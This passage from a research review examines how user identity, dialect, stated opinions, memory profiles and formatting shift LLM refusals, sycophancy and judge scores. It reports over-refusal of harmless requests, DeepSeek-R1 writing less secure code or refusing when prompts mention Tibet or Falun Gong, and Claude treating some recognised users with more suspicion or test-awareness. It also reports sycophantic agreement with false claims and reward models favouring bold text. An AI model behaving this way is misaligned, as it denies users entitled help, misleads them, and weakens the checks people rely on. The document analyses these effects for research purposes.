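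"Persona" also means different things in the two studies. Li and colleagues' biographies describe the person asking. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues asked the model whether, for instance, a Black person would call a text offensive, so the persona is part of the question. A model that declines to guess what Black people think may be avoiding a stereotype, which some people would call reasonable.

Giving the model itself a persona can also change how often it refuses. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) asked OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B to share out points between members of two groups, a classic test of favouritism. The model refused 23.8% of the time when the prompt named the experiment but gave it no persona. Adding a warm, cooperative persona cut refusals to 2.5%, and adding a sceptical, independent one cut them to 1.9%. Personas therefore lowered refusals here,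 but they raised them in Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues' experiment. Bose tested only one model and these two personas on this task, so it is unclear whether any role at all would have had the same effect.

Naming the experiment also affected refusals. It raised them from 14.4% to 23.8% when the groups were supposed admirers of the painters Klee and Kandinsky, but lowered them from 19.4% to 10.0% when the groups had nonsense names and members assigned by coin toss. Bose almost missed these effects because the software searched for refusals with straight apostrophes and the model wrote curly ones. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues may also have missed some refusals, because they identify them by opening phrases such as "I'm sorry", without a human check.

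Finally, the identity may belong to the people a request is about. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, among religious groups, the models it tested refused requests about Jews or Muslims most often and requests about Taoists least often. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) varied both the teller of a joke and its target. Claude refused 20 points more often when the prompt identified the teller of a joke about bisexual people as straight. Identifying the teller as blind lowered refusals by 15.6 points on average. The paper treats both shifts as unfair, which is debatable because a joke about disability can mean something different when a disabled person tells it.

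### Stating an identity and sounding like it

Quiz questions make a cleaner test because the right answer doesn't depend on who asks. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) put short biographies of the user before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, declined to choose an answer almost 11% of the time for users with little education who were not native English speakers, compared with 3.6% without a biography. Its refusals to discuss topics such as nuclear power and weapons with less educated users from Iran or Russia may reflect excessive caution, but its refusals to discuss anatomy and women's health with them are harder to explain. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language, including imitations of broken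 English, in about 44% of those to less educated users.

GPT-4 and Llama 3 had no such gap in refusals, and current versions of Claude may not have one either.

Real users seldom state their education or ethnicity, but their language may suggest it. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared the effects of stated identity and dialect on Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B. They asked the models to respond in one sentence to each of 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In one condition, the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In the other, the user gave no personal details but wrote the instruction in African American or Singaporean English. Refusals rose when the user said he was Black and fell almost to zero when the instruction was in dialect.

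Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak" and suggest that safety training makes models more sensitive to explicit words for identity than to other signs of it. "Jailbreak" seems too strong, because it normally means a trick for getting harmful help out of a model, and refusing to respond to a line from Wikipedia is usually a false refusal. The dialect speakers therefore mostly got better service, although the models' answers to them on politics and religion were also more negative.

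The cause is also uncertain because a single sentence represents each dialect, and the two sentences differ in more than dialect. The African American one opens with "Yo" and asks for a "quick lil' one-sentence response", while the standard English one is neutral in tone and doesn't mention needing help. Any of these differences might have made the models more willing to answer. An informal request in standard English would have helped separate the effect of tone from that of dialect. Haq and Saldías deliberately kept the wording tightly controlled, and they say that their results concern artificial signals of dialect, not natural speech. Still, stated race and dialect pushed decisions in opposite directions, as they also did when Cyberey and colleagues had models judge defendants.

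### A place name in the developer's instructions

Some cues describe the setting rather than the person asking. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tests whether DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, writes worse code when its instructions mention subjects that are sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party. The researchers varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before any user writes to it. The basic version described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code. The researchers then added phrases such as "for a financial institution" or "based in Tibet" in 121 configurations. They gave each model 50 coding tasks per configuration and ran each task five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. They ran the downloadable version of DeepSeek-R1 directly, so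 filters in DeepSeek's app could not have affected the results.

With no added phrase, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the system prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe vulnerabilities. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, which is correct in relative terms. The absolute increase is 8.2 percentage points.

The comparison is confounded because the prompt with the higher rate mentions both Tibet and an industrial control system, while the baseline mentions neither. A better test would keep the control system and change only the place. CrowdStrike also tried the phrase "based in the USA", which would have made a natural placebo. Tests of code generation need a placebo too, because *The Language of Security* (2026) reports that removing a single part of a sentence from a coding prompt significantly changes how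 often open models write insecure code.

The 27.2% is also one of many results, each based on 250 answers. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, a simple unpaired test of 27.2% against 19% gives a p-value of about 0.03, while a Bonferroni correction for 121 configurations would require a p-value below 0.0005. Matching the answers by task or pooling all the prompts that mention Tibet would give a more sensitive test. CrowdStrike reports significantly less secure code when prompts mention Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, but it publishes neither the tests nor a correction for the number of tests. The overall pattern is therefore more believable than the size of the effect in its most quoted example.

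An LLM judge graded the code. On 85 answers that a human also graded, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. That overall accuracy is good, but the judge could still be harsher on code that mentions Tibet. Human graders could settle this by grading the same code with the place names removed.

DeepSeek-R1 also refused outright in 45% of cases when the code was for Falun Gong, while the Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, its reasoning included a remark that the group was sensitive, a decision to focus on the technical side and a detailed plan, yet the final answer was a one-line refusal. There was no outside filter, so the refusal must have come from the model itself.

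CrowdStrike sells security products, some of them for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in persuading companies that coding assistants need closer checks. It doesn't name the two Western models it uses for comparison, which makes their results hard to reproduce. To explain the insecure code, it conjectures that training the model to follow the party's values may have led it to associate words like "Uyghurs" with negative traits, which then affected unrelated work. It considers deliberate sabotage unlikely. A more mundane possibility is that any unusual phrase in the system prompt makes the code a little worse. CrowdStrike could have tested this by using a remote place with no political significance.

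### Users whom a model recognises

Most experiments with personas use invented people. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *User awareness in frontier models*, used real ones. Their report, published with the AI research organisation Transluce, starts from the fact that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gives the model the email address of the user's account. They built 280 identities, each with an email address, a folder named after the user and a short note of the user's name and background. There were four groups of 70:

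- famous people in AI, with an emphasis on safety researchers
- unknown people with the same employers as the famous ones
- famous people outside AI, such as actors and athletes
- ordinary Americans, as a baseline

The second group separates the effect of a famous name from that of an employer. The items were the same for every identity, about 100 per task. Claude Sonnet 5 answered borderline requests, predicted its own conduct in ethical dilemmas and estimated its chance of solving very hard exam questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded other answers from 1 to 10. None of these tasks related to the user.

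For the borderline requests, GPT-5.5 labelled each response without seeing who had asked. It recorded whether Claude refused, gave substantive help, or was suspicious, meaning that Claude refused, questioned the user's motives or demanded a justification. On average, Claude refused famous people in AI about as often as anyone else, but its treatment of individuals varied. Claude was suspicious of Amanda Askell, who leads the training of its character at Anthropic, 7.3 points less often than of the average ordinary user, and gave her substantive help 8.1 points more often. It was suspicious of Emily Bender, a linguist known for her criticism of large language models, 14 points more often and gave her substantive help 13 points less often.

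Bender's result is more solid than Askell's. Zhong and colleagues estimate that chance alone gives a user's suspicion rate over 100 requests a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. Bender's shift is five times that. Askell's is the average of two runs, with a drop of 11 points for her published email address and only 3.3 for an address the researchers made up from her name and employer. The second drop is not much larger than chance would produce.

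It is also less clear than it was for football teams whether the user's identity should count. An alignment researcher may have a professional reason to ask a borderline question, and a logged-in account is some evidence of who is asking, so some extra trust in Askell could be justified. There is no obvious similar reason to distrust Bender, whose views on language models don't make a borderline request more dangerous. Zhong and colleagues stress that the shifts are not evidence about the people themselves and almost certainly arose by accident in training.

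The other tasks gave smaller but more consistent effects. When the user was identified as a famous person in AI, Claude was on average 1.4 points less confident that it would act as it had just said it would, and put its chance of solving a hard question 1.5 points lower. Its grades were 0.11 points lower out of 10. The unknown people with the same employers produced smaller shifts in the same direction. For Askell, Claude's confidence in its own conduct fell by 5.0 points, nearly eight standard deviations outside the range for ordinary users. Safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 identities but took the top five places, and eight of the top ten, in a ranking by average size of shift. In the grading task, telling the model to be objective narrowed the gap, and three of four detailed marking schemes closed it.

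Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with four invented users on 24 models from six families. Confidence was lower for Askell than for two ordinary users with Gmail addresses in 22 models, and grades were lower in at least 21. After correction for multiple tests, the difference in confidence was significant for 16 models and the difference in grades for 12 or 13, depending on how the researchers presented the answer. No model had significantly higher confidence or grades for Askell. This comparison didn't include borderline requests, so it can't show whether the differences in suspicion are equally widespread.

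A full rerun on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, suggests that they may not be. Confidence and grades fell there too, but no individual had a significant shift in suspicion. The top of the ranking also changed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warnings about AI, came first and Askell came 45th. Angel Diaz, an invented person with an address at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, came second, compared with 37th on Claude. An employer's name could therefore affect GLM-5.2 as much as a famous person's name. The run used a plain system prompt instead of Claude Code, which might explain some of the difference.

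Claude's reasoning hardly ever mentioned who the user was. Zhong and colleagues checked 14,066 responses from the main runs, covering the identities with the largest shifts, and found a reference to the user's identity in 118 of them (0.84%). In 1.5%, the reasoning mentioned that the exchange might be a test. When they switched off Claude's reasoning, the average drop in confidence when the user was presented as a famous person in AI was still 80 to 83% as large, so most of the effect doesn't depend on written reasoning.

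When the user's background openly described a job testing Claude for misbehaviour, however, confidence fell by 3.8 points, but by only 1.7 with reasoning off. For some of these users, the model discussed the possibility of a test in 48% of its responses. A tester who uses job descriptions in place of real names would therefore be studying a partly different effect that is much easier to spot.

Older models mentioned a recognised user more often in their reasoning. In the runs with 24 models, GLM-4.6 referred to the user in 64% of its reasoning traces and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%, although their answers still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash is an exception among recent models, at 63%. Some of the decline may come from companies often releasing only a summary of a model's reasoning, which can leave out a passing remark about the user. Either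 way, someone who can read only what the company releases is unlikely to notice the effect.

The study probably shows larger effects than a random choice of tasks would. Zhong and colleagues ran a pilot, kept the tasks in which identity seemed to matter, and chose Claude models that had shown strong effects. For example, they dropped a task in which the model judged whether a transcript contained cheating, because the pilot found no effect there. In general, identity seemed to have less effect on tasks with clear right answers.

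### Differences that a refusal rate can hide

All four studies found that a model's help can depend on something unrelated to the request. Three of them also suggest that an overall refusal rate is a poor way to detect this. If Li and colleagues had pooled their left-leaning and right-leaning requests, GPT-3.5's refusal rates would have been 56% for conservatives and 58% for liberals, which would have almost hidden the effect of politics. Claude's average refusal rate hid a difference of about 21 points in how much suspicion Askell and Bender faced.

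A model may also give a worse answer instead of refusing. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, DeepSeek-R1 wrote payment software for a financial institution in Tibet that had passwords or keys written into the code and wasn't valid PHP. The model still told the user that the software followed PayPal's best practices, which gave the user less reason to look elsewhere than a refusal would have.

The effects also often differ between models. Askell ranked first with Claude but 45th with GLM-5.2, and Claude 3 Opus turned away less educated users when GPT-4 did not. A newer model can also do worse than the one before it, as when Google's second generation of Gemma models refused harmless labelling tasks more often than the first. A developer therefore can't rely on tests of another company's model or of its own previous one.

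The effects researchers find also depend on which cues they test. Zhong and colleagues filled their list with safety researchers because they suspected those names would matter, and a list of economists or judges might have revealed other effects. CrowdStrike says political triggers were fairly easy to anticipate in a Chinese model, and it suspects other models have triggers of their own.

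## Which ways of stating an opinion make a model agree?

GPT-3.5 tended to refuse requests that clashed with a user's declared politics. A user can also sway a model just by giving an opinion on the question being asked, and how far the model follows depends partly on how the user words that opinion. The main recent experiments have produced conflicting results about which wordings matter, partly because of how the researchers worded their tests.

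### Questions, statements and convictions

Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, compared questions with assertions of the same claim. The team, mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, started with 40 yes-or-no questions that have no settled answer, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. The questions covered hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine. A language model turned each one into ten assertions, using five phrasings with a positive and a negative version of each. One phrasing stated the claim outright. The other four presented it as a belief ("I believe that...") or a conviction ("I am convinced that..."), held by either "I" or "the user".

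GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to each of the 440 prompts ten times. Two LLM judges then scored every response out of 15, giving 0 to 3 points for each of five faults: excessive agreement, flattery, avoiding disagreement, alignment with the user's preferences and validation seeking.

Questions scored close to zero, and assertions scored 24 percentage points higher. If that means 24% of the scale, the average gap is 3.6 points. But the median score was 1, so relatively few very sycophantic responses must account for most of the gap.

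The statistical model behind these results also estimates how much each change of wording matters. The table gives these estimates as the odds that a response scores above any given level.

| Change of wording | Odds of a higher sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| From a question to a plain statement | about 16 times as high |
| From a plain statement to a belief | 2.4 times |
| From a belief to a conviction | 1.1 times |
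| From "the user" to "I" | 1.2 times |

Dubois and colleagues conclude that sycophancy rises with the certainty a user expresses. The order of the results fits, but sycophancy rises very little from belief to conviction, which is the cleanest test of certainty. It rises more from a plain statement to a belief, although in ordinary English "I believe that al dente pasta is better" is usually less certain than "al dente pasta is better". That larger rise may come from mentioning somebody's opinion at all.

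The gap between questions and assertions has a similar problem, because some of it reflects whether the user gave an opinion rather than how they phrased it. A neutral question contains no opinion, so a response to it can hardly agree too much or avoid disagreeing.

The practical remedy, rewriting the user's assertion as a question, doesn't depend on settling this. In one version, a separate model does the rewriting and passes on only the question. In another, the answering model rewrites the assertion itself before it responds. Compared with a control prompt, the two-model version cut the odds of a higher score by about 81% and the one-model version by about 62%. Telling the model to respond "without being sycophantic" cut them by about 46%, and changing "I believe" to "the user believes" cut them by only about 21%.

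Rewriting probably works because it hides the user's opinion, so the model can't lean towards it. But this also stops the model from responding to the person who holds that opinion, and Dubois and colleagues warn that rewriting could subtly change what someone is asking, especially about their health. They did not test whether answers stay factually accurate. *Ask Don't Tell*, the UK AI Security Institute's web page summarising the paper, suggests that users can do the same by asking whether something is true instead of saying they believe it.

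The absolute scores deserve little weight because they depend heavily on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged much more harshly than GPT-5, and the gap between the two judges' scores was nearly as large as the gap between the most sycophantic model, GPT-4o, and the least, GPT-5. Comparisons between wordings are more reliable because both judges graded every wording.

### "We think the answer is X"

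When a question is debatable, it is hard to tell whether a model is wrong to agree. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) avoided this problem in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* by using about 42,600 trivia and science questions with short, checkable answers. They asked 14 open-weight models these questions, first without an opinion and then with a correct or an incorrect one. They framed the opinion in 21 ways, varying features such as the user's confidence, the source of the claim and the stakes.

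The strongest framing by far presented the opinion as one that the user and the model shared. When that opinion was wrong, average accuracy fell by 0.29, to 0.28. The next strongest, "An expert in this area said the answer is X", lowered it by 0.16. The opinion also shifted the answers in the other framings, but the size of the shift hardly depended on whether users called themselves experts, said they would be evaluating the response or told the model not to let them down. Within each of these groups of framings, accuracy varied by at most 0.02.

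The 0.29 drop in accuracy for "we" may overstate sycophancy, because that framing also changes the question. The model reads "We think the answer is X" and then "What do we think the answer is?", to which the literal answer is X. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that this may turn the task into continuing a scenario. Another of their framings keeps "We think the answer is X" but asks what "you" think. The expert framing caused the second-largest drop overall, so the version with "you" can't have lowered accuracy by more than 0.16. At least 0.13 of the 0.29 therefore comes from asking what "we" think, and that part may well be reading comprehension instead of sycophancy.

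### Why the studies disagree

Both studies found that a user's stated confidence affects whether the model agrees. The wording explains the larger effect in the factual study, since "I am not very sure" and "I am very sure" differ much more in confidence than "I believe" and "I am convinced". The factual study could not have reproduced the large effect of questions, because all its prompts contain a question.

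The main conflict between studies is over authority and social pressure, which earlier studies had found to be strong triggers. Seo and colleagues partly attribute this to the type of question. Earlier tests often included questions that look factual but have disputable answers, such as who the father of physics is, and it makes more sense to defer to someone on those.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the multiple-choice questions that Ravikiran and Vohra used also had right answers, and models often abandoned them when an expert supposedly disagreed. The two results fit together better if we distinguish between users who cite an expert and users who claim to be one. Citing an expert had a strong effect in both studies, while claiming to be one added almost nothing in the study that tested it.

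Still, the type of question probably matters for some cues. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models descriptions of invented users. The descriptions changed how models handled advice and debates but had no systematic effect on sycophancy in factual questions. Dubois and colleagues scored the tone and content of long responses from commercial models, while Seo and colleagues checked one-phrase answers from open-weight ones, so any of these differences could explain why their results differ. Measuring how much the type of question matters would require testing the same framings on both types with the same models and scoring.

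### Two confounds in a benchmark

Small differences between prompts can also distort a published benchmark's results. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) examined SycEval, a 2025 benchmark that challenges a model's answers and counts how often the model gives way. SycEval had reported that models give way more often when the objection comes with the question than when it follows the model's answer (61.75% versus 56.52% on mathematics problems).

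Early and late objections differ in content as well as timing. After the model has answered, the user can simply say it is wrong and ask if it is sure, but before then there is no answer to object to, so the prompt has to name an alternative. At the two weaker of SycEval's four levels of pressure, therefore, only the early objection names an answer. Gupta and colleagues added the missing condition, in which a late objection also names an answer, and measured how often the model ended up with the answer the user was pushing.

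| Model and task | Effect of naming an answer | Effect of objecting early, with an answer named both times |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 points | −14.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, free-form | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free-form | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

In three of the five comparisons, the effect of timing reversed once both objections named an answer. For Llama-3.1-8B in the free-form test, naming an answer made a difference of almost 50 points at the two weaker levels of pressure. The difference was only a few points at the two stronger levels, where SycEval's late objections already name an answer. We would expect this pattern if naming an answer is the cause.

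The other confound is the position of an instruction included only to make grading easier, such as a request to reply with a single letter. Moving it from the objection to the original question made Qwen2.5-3B give in to the objection 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often, on the same 36 questions. Neither shift is firmly established on its own, but the difference between the models is significant (p = 0.0059). A benchmark could therefore rank two models differently depending on where it places a formatting request. In a free-form test, moving one sentence without rewording it made Llama-3.1-8B give in 5.1 points less often and had no effect on Qwen3-4B.

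The length of the reply may be part of the reason. In the multiple-choice test, when the instruction came with the objection, Llama-3.1-8B typically replied with a single character and gave way 80.1% of the time. When the instruction was in the question instead, it typically wrote 284 characters and engaged with the user's argument. With no instruction, it gave way 59.5% of the time.

Gupta and colleagues tested only three small open-weight models, while SycEval tested commercial ones, so they can't say how much of SycEval's original gap comes from naming. But their method of putting the prompts side by side and listing every difference is easy to apply elsewhere. It would have revealed the changed question in the "we" framing and the missing opinion in the neutral questions.

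### Pushing in both directions

SWAY, a measure from Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, avoids the problem of the neutral question because every prompt contains an opinion. Each prompt comes in two versions that push the model in opposite directions, such as "I'm certain OP is the asshole" and "I'm certain OP is not the asshole", where OP is the author of a post on a Reddit forum about personal conflicts. The model answers with a single word or letter, so the measure needs neither an LLM judge nor a correct answer. The score is

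*S* = log₁₀[(*P*(answer, when pushed towards it) + τ) / (*P*(answer, when pushed away from it) + τ)]

Here *P* is the share of prompts on which the model gives a chosen answer, such as "yes", and τ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a model answers "yes" to 80% of questions when pushed towards "yes" and to 40% when pushed away from it, the ratio is 2 and the score is about 0.3. The score is 0 if the push has no effect and below 0 if the model's answers shift in the opposite direction.

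Bhalla and Gligorić tested six models on 500 prompts from each of three sources: the Reddit forum, pairs of answers to compare, and debate questions. On the Reddit posts, average scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3, or ratios of about 1.3 and 3.3. Scores generally rose as users sounded more certain, but on debate questions Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned against users who sounded certain.

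The results also support the advice to ask questions, this time without the confound, because SWAY's leading questions, such as "Isn't it certainly A?", do convey an opinion. They often had the weakest effect of any phrasing. When Llama 4 Scout compared pairs of answers, leading questions had almost no effect at any level of certainty, while commands such as "Consider that it's certainly A" raised its score to 1.83. Commands produced agreement most consistently overall, although a model that obeys one may be following an instruction rather than flattering the user.

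The highest scores can be misleading. A score like Mistral Large 3's 5.97 for one kind of command is possible only if the model never chose the answer when pushed away from it, and the size of the score then depends on τ, which is 0.000001. Taken literally, 5.97 means that the push made an answer almost a million times as likely, but one exception among the 500 prompts would have lowered the score to about 2.7. For extreme cases like this, the plain difference between the two percentages is more informative.

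Bhalla and Gligorić also tried two remedies on the debate questions. Telling models not to be sycophantic helped some of them but made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic, and it had the least effect when the user sounded most certain. The other remedy has the model work through five steps, including considering what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 1.40 to 0.02 for the most certain users and brought most of the other models close to zero, but it made Claude Haiku 4.5 lean further against the user. Some of the improvement over the plain instruction may come from letting the model reason at all, because the plain instruction allowed only a one-word answer.

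### When following the user is reasonable

A common objection to all these tests is that users sometimes know things, so a model that moves towards their view may be doing what it should. Suppose a model thinks answer A is 70% likely and answer B 30% likely, and the user says B. By Bayes' rule,

new odds of B = old odds of B × (chance the user says B if B is right) / (chance the user says B if A is right)

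If users like this one are right 80% of the time, the new odds of B are (0.3 / 0.7) × (0.8 / 0.2) = 1.71, which makes B 63% likely, and the model should switch. If they are right 60% of the time, B is only 39% likely and the model should stay with A. Counting switches would give a switch the same score in both cases.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) make the most developed case that sycophancy is a fault in how models update on information in their context, rather than an attempt to please. They added false claims to exam questions that GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 could answer correctly. Claims from credible outside sources influenced the models far more than the user's own belief did, and sources described as more accurate had more influence. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different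 wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly gave the source's answer.

The models also followed the user about as often when told that only a private grader would see the answer, which is hard to explain if they were seeking the user's approval. But the prompts in both conditions included a statement that the score depended only on factual correctness, which may have discouraged flattery. A habit that a model learned from human approval could also persist when the user won't see the answer.

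Human approval seems to be a weaker cause of models' agreement than researchers often assume, though. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets of human preferences, the kind of data used to train reward models that favour agreement. People preferred the more agreeable answer somewhat more often, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

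Testing correct and incorrect claims separately partly answers the objection. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines sycophantic agreement as repeating a user's false claim and genuine agreement as repeating a true one. Gupta and colleagues' results show that a combined figure can hide this difference. In the multiple-choice test, naming an answer made Qwen3-4B adopt the user's answer 14.1 percentage points more often. The whole increase came from questions it had got wrong, where its adoption of the correct answer rose from 13.8% to 42.4%. On questions it had got right, it abandoned its answer 2.0% of the time without a named answer and 1.0% with one. Qwen2.5-3B also adopted more correct suggestions, but its rate of abandoning correct answers rose from 18.5% to 43.5%.

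Seo and colleagues found a similar asymmetry across their 14 models. Models abandoned 19.5% of their correct answers when the user stated an incorrect opinion, and corrected 52.8% of their wrong answers when the user stated a correct one. This could mean that models can recognise a correct answer, or only that they change wrong answers more readily, whatever the user suggests. Telling these apart would also require knowing how often models switch from one wrong answer to another that the user suggests, which the study didn't measure. Some of the "incorrect" opinions may also not be clearly wrong. One of the questions on which models changed their answers most often to match the user's incorrect opinion asks what sort of creature a water moccasin is. For questions like this, the "incorrect" answer was sometimes a broader or narrower label, such as "reptile" or "viper" for a snake.

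Shapira and colleagues argue that an update should be judged by the support available at the time rather than by whether the user was right, because the model doesn't know the correct answer when it decides. A user may cite a good source that turns out to be wrong, or make a bare guess that turns out to be right. On this view, separate tests of correct and incorrect claims measure the benefits and harms of following users, but they can't show that a particular switch was unreasonable.

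To distinguish sycophancy from updating on evidence, the experimenter has to control the evidence. Bhalla and Gligorić argue that SWAY does this because "I'm certain" adds no facts or arguments, so any shift must be a response to pressure. Their argument is mostly convincing for debate questions, where a stranger's certainty is little evidence for an answer, but less so for factual questions, because people who are sure tend to be right more often than people who are guessing. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, the models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. This is a stronger sign of sycophancy, because updating on evidence doesn't explain the difference unless users are better informed than third parties.

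The objection also affects how to judge remedies. In tests that included both helpful and harmful suggestions, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and a trustworthy source's answer 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic if only the user's answers are counted, but both models adopted the user's answer about four fifths as often as the trustworthy source's. The difference between the models may arise because Opus 5 is surer of its first answers. But prompts that told a model not to defer to the user also made that same model less willing to follow reliable sources, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the four commercial models).

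Shapira and colleagues found signs that deferring to users and accepting credible corrections partly share a mechanism in two small open-weight models. They chose 1,000 of the billions of weights, only because these supported deference to users, and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic, but they also accepted fewer corrections from credible sources, while their general abilities hardly changed. When the researchers chose weights again using only claims from reliable sources, about a third were the same, compared with 70 to 85% when they repeated the original selection with different examples.

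This trade-off may be avoidable. With the five-step method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to factual evidence for or against a claim, although Bhalla and Gligorić checked this on only one model. Rewriting an assertion as a question could in principle also preserve the response to evidence, if it removed the opinion and kept any evidence that came with it. The assertions in the rewriting experiment contained no evidence, so it did not test this.

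### What the model remembers about the user

Many assistants now store a profile of the user or retrieve earlier conversations, so a model may know the user's opinions before they state any. A few demographic details seem to matter less than one might expect. Kelley and Riedl gave models random combinations of a user's age, gender, education, employment and personality. The models became more emotionally validating, but the effect on the substance of their answers depended on the setting. They questioned the user's assumptions more often when giving personal advice, blamed the user about as often as before when judging who was at fault in a conflict, and became more open to the user's position in debates. Checks indicated that neither the extra text nor the demographic details alone produced these effects.

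In a ten-round debate, one Qwen model abandoned its position significantly more often when its opponent's arguments drew on invented personal experience. This is a less clear case of sycophancy because relevant experience is also a kind of evidence.

Profiles have a clearer effect when they fit what the user is saying. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages for invented users. Each message contained a claim they had already labelled by how well founded it was, so they could count only inappropriate agreement. Placing the user's own profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 0.3 to 21.4 percentage points, with an average of 6.97. A different user's profile made little difference, so the extra text can't be the cause. The researchers designed the messages to invite agreement and matched them to the profiles, so the increase could be smaller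 in ordinary use.

The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. Long conversations about science and mathematics slightly reduced inappropriate agreement. Personal conversations raised it by 1.7 to 2.55 points, even when they came from a different user, so they may make a model more likely to agree regardless of what they reveal about the person.

Real users' histories can have much larger effects. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 students used a chatbot for two weeks, sending 90 messages on average. The researchers then had models give personal advice with and without context from these conversations, and an LLM judge rated how readily the advice sided with the user. A short memory profile of the user increased agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1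 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even after artificial conversations unrelated to the user, so for that model a long context is enough to cause some of the effect.

Jain and colleagues also asked the students how well explanations of political topics reflected their views. The explanations moved towards a student's views only when the model could infer those views from the conversations. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred them at least somewhat accurately for 71% of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. A test that supplies a history without political content would miss this effect.

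Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested profiles and retrieved memories separately and together on 13 models. Their measure of sycophancy worsened by 61.7% on average. They included past conversations close to the topic of each question to make the models more likely to use them, so the figure reflects a hard test rather than typical use.

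*Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports that models with a memory system are more sycophantic than models that read the full earlier conversation. Much of the increase arises when the system extracts what to remember, possibly because a short note keeps the user's opinion but drops the doubts and corrections that surrounded it. Giving a model the same note with and without those corrections would test this.

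## Which superficial features raise scores from reward models and judges?

A user's stated opinion can also bias reward models and LLM judges, but most tests instead vary the answer's length, layout or opening phrase.

### Bold text, lists and links

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested six features in *From Lists to Emojis*. For each feature, they took 200 answers that contained it and removed it to create counterfactual pairs. GPT-4 Turbo and six open-weight preference models then chose between the two versions. The table gives some of the win rates for the version with the feature, where 50% would mean no preference.

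| Model | Bold text | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 75.0% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% |

Bold text raised scores from all of these models, while emojis and links raised scores from some and lowered them from others. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained to reduce several other biases. The retraining weakened the preference for bold text but strengthened the one for lists.

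Zhang and colleagues only removed features, so awkward gaps left by the removal could explain some of the preference. RATE's second rewrite is meant to correct for side effects of this kind. Removing a link may also remove information.

A win rate shows how often a feature raises the score, but not by how much. Suppose people choose the version with bold text 60% of the time when two answers are otherwise equal. In the Bradley–Terry model, that is a score gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. A reward model that learned this preference perfectly would add 0.41 to every answer with bold text, so the bold version would win every pair. A mild human preference can therefore produce a win rate near 100%.

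In two sets of preference data, preferred answers were more likely than rejected ones to contain formatting. In about 50,000 comparisons by users of the Chatbot Arena website, 38.8% of preferred answers contained a list, compared with 31.7% of rejected ones. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, where GPT-4 chose between answers, 42.8% of preferred answers contained bold text, compared with 16.8% of rejected ones. These are raw comparisons, though, and the differences may arise because better models use more formatting.

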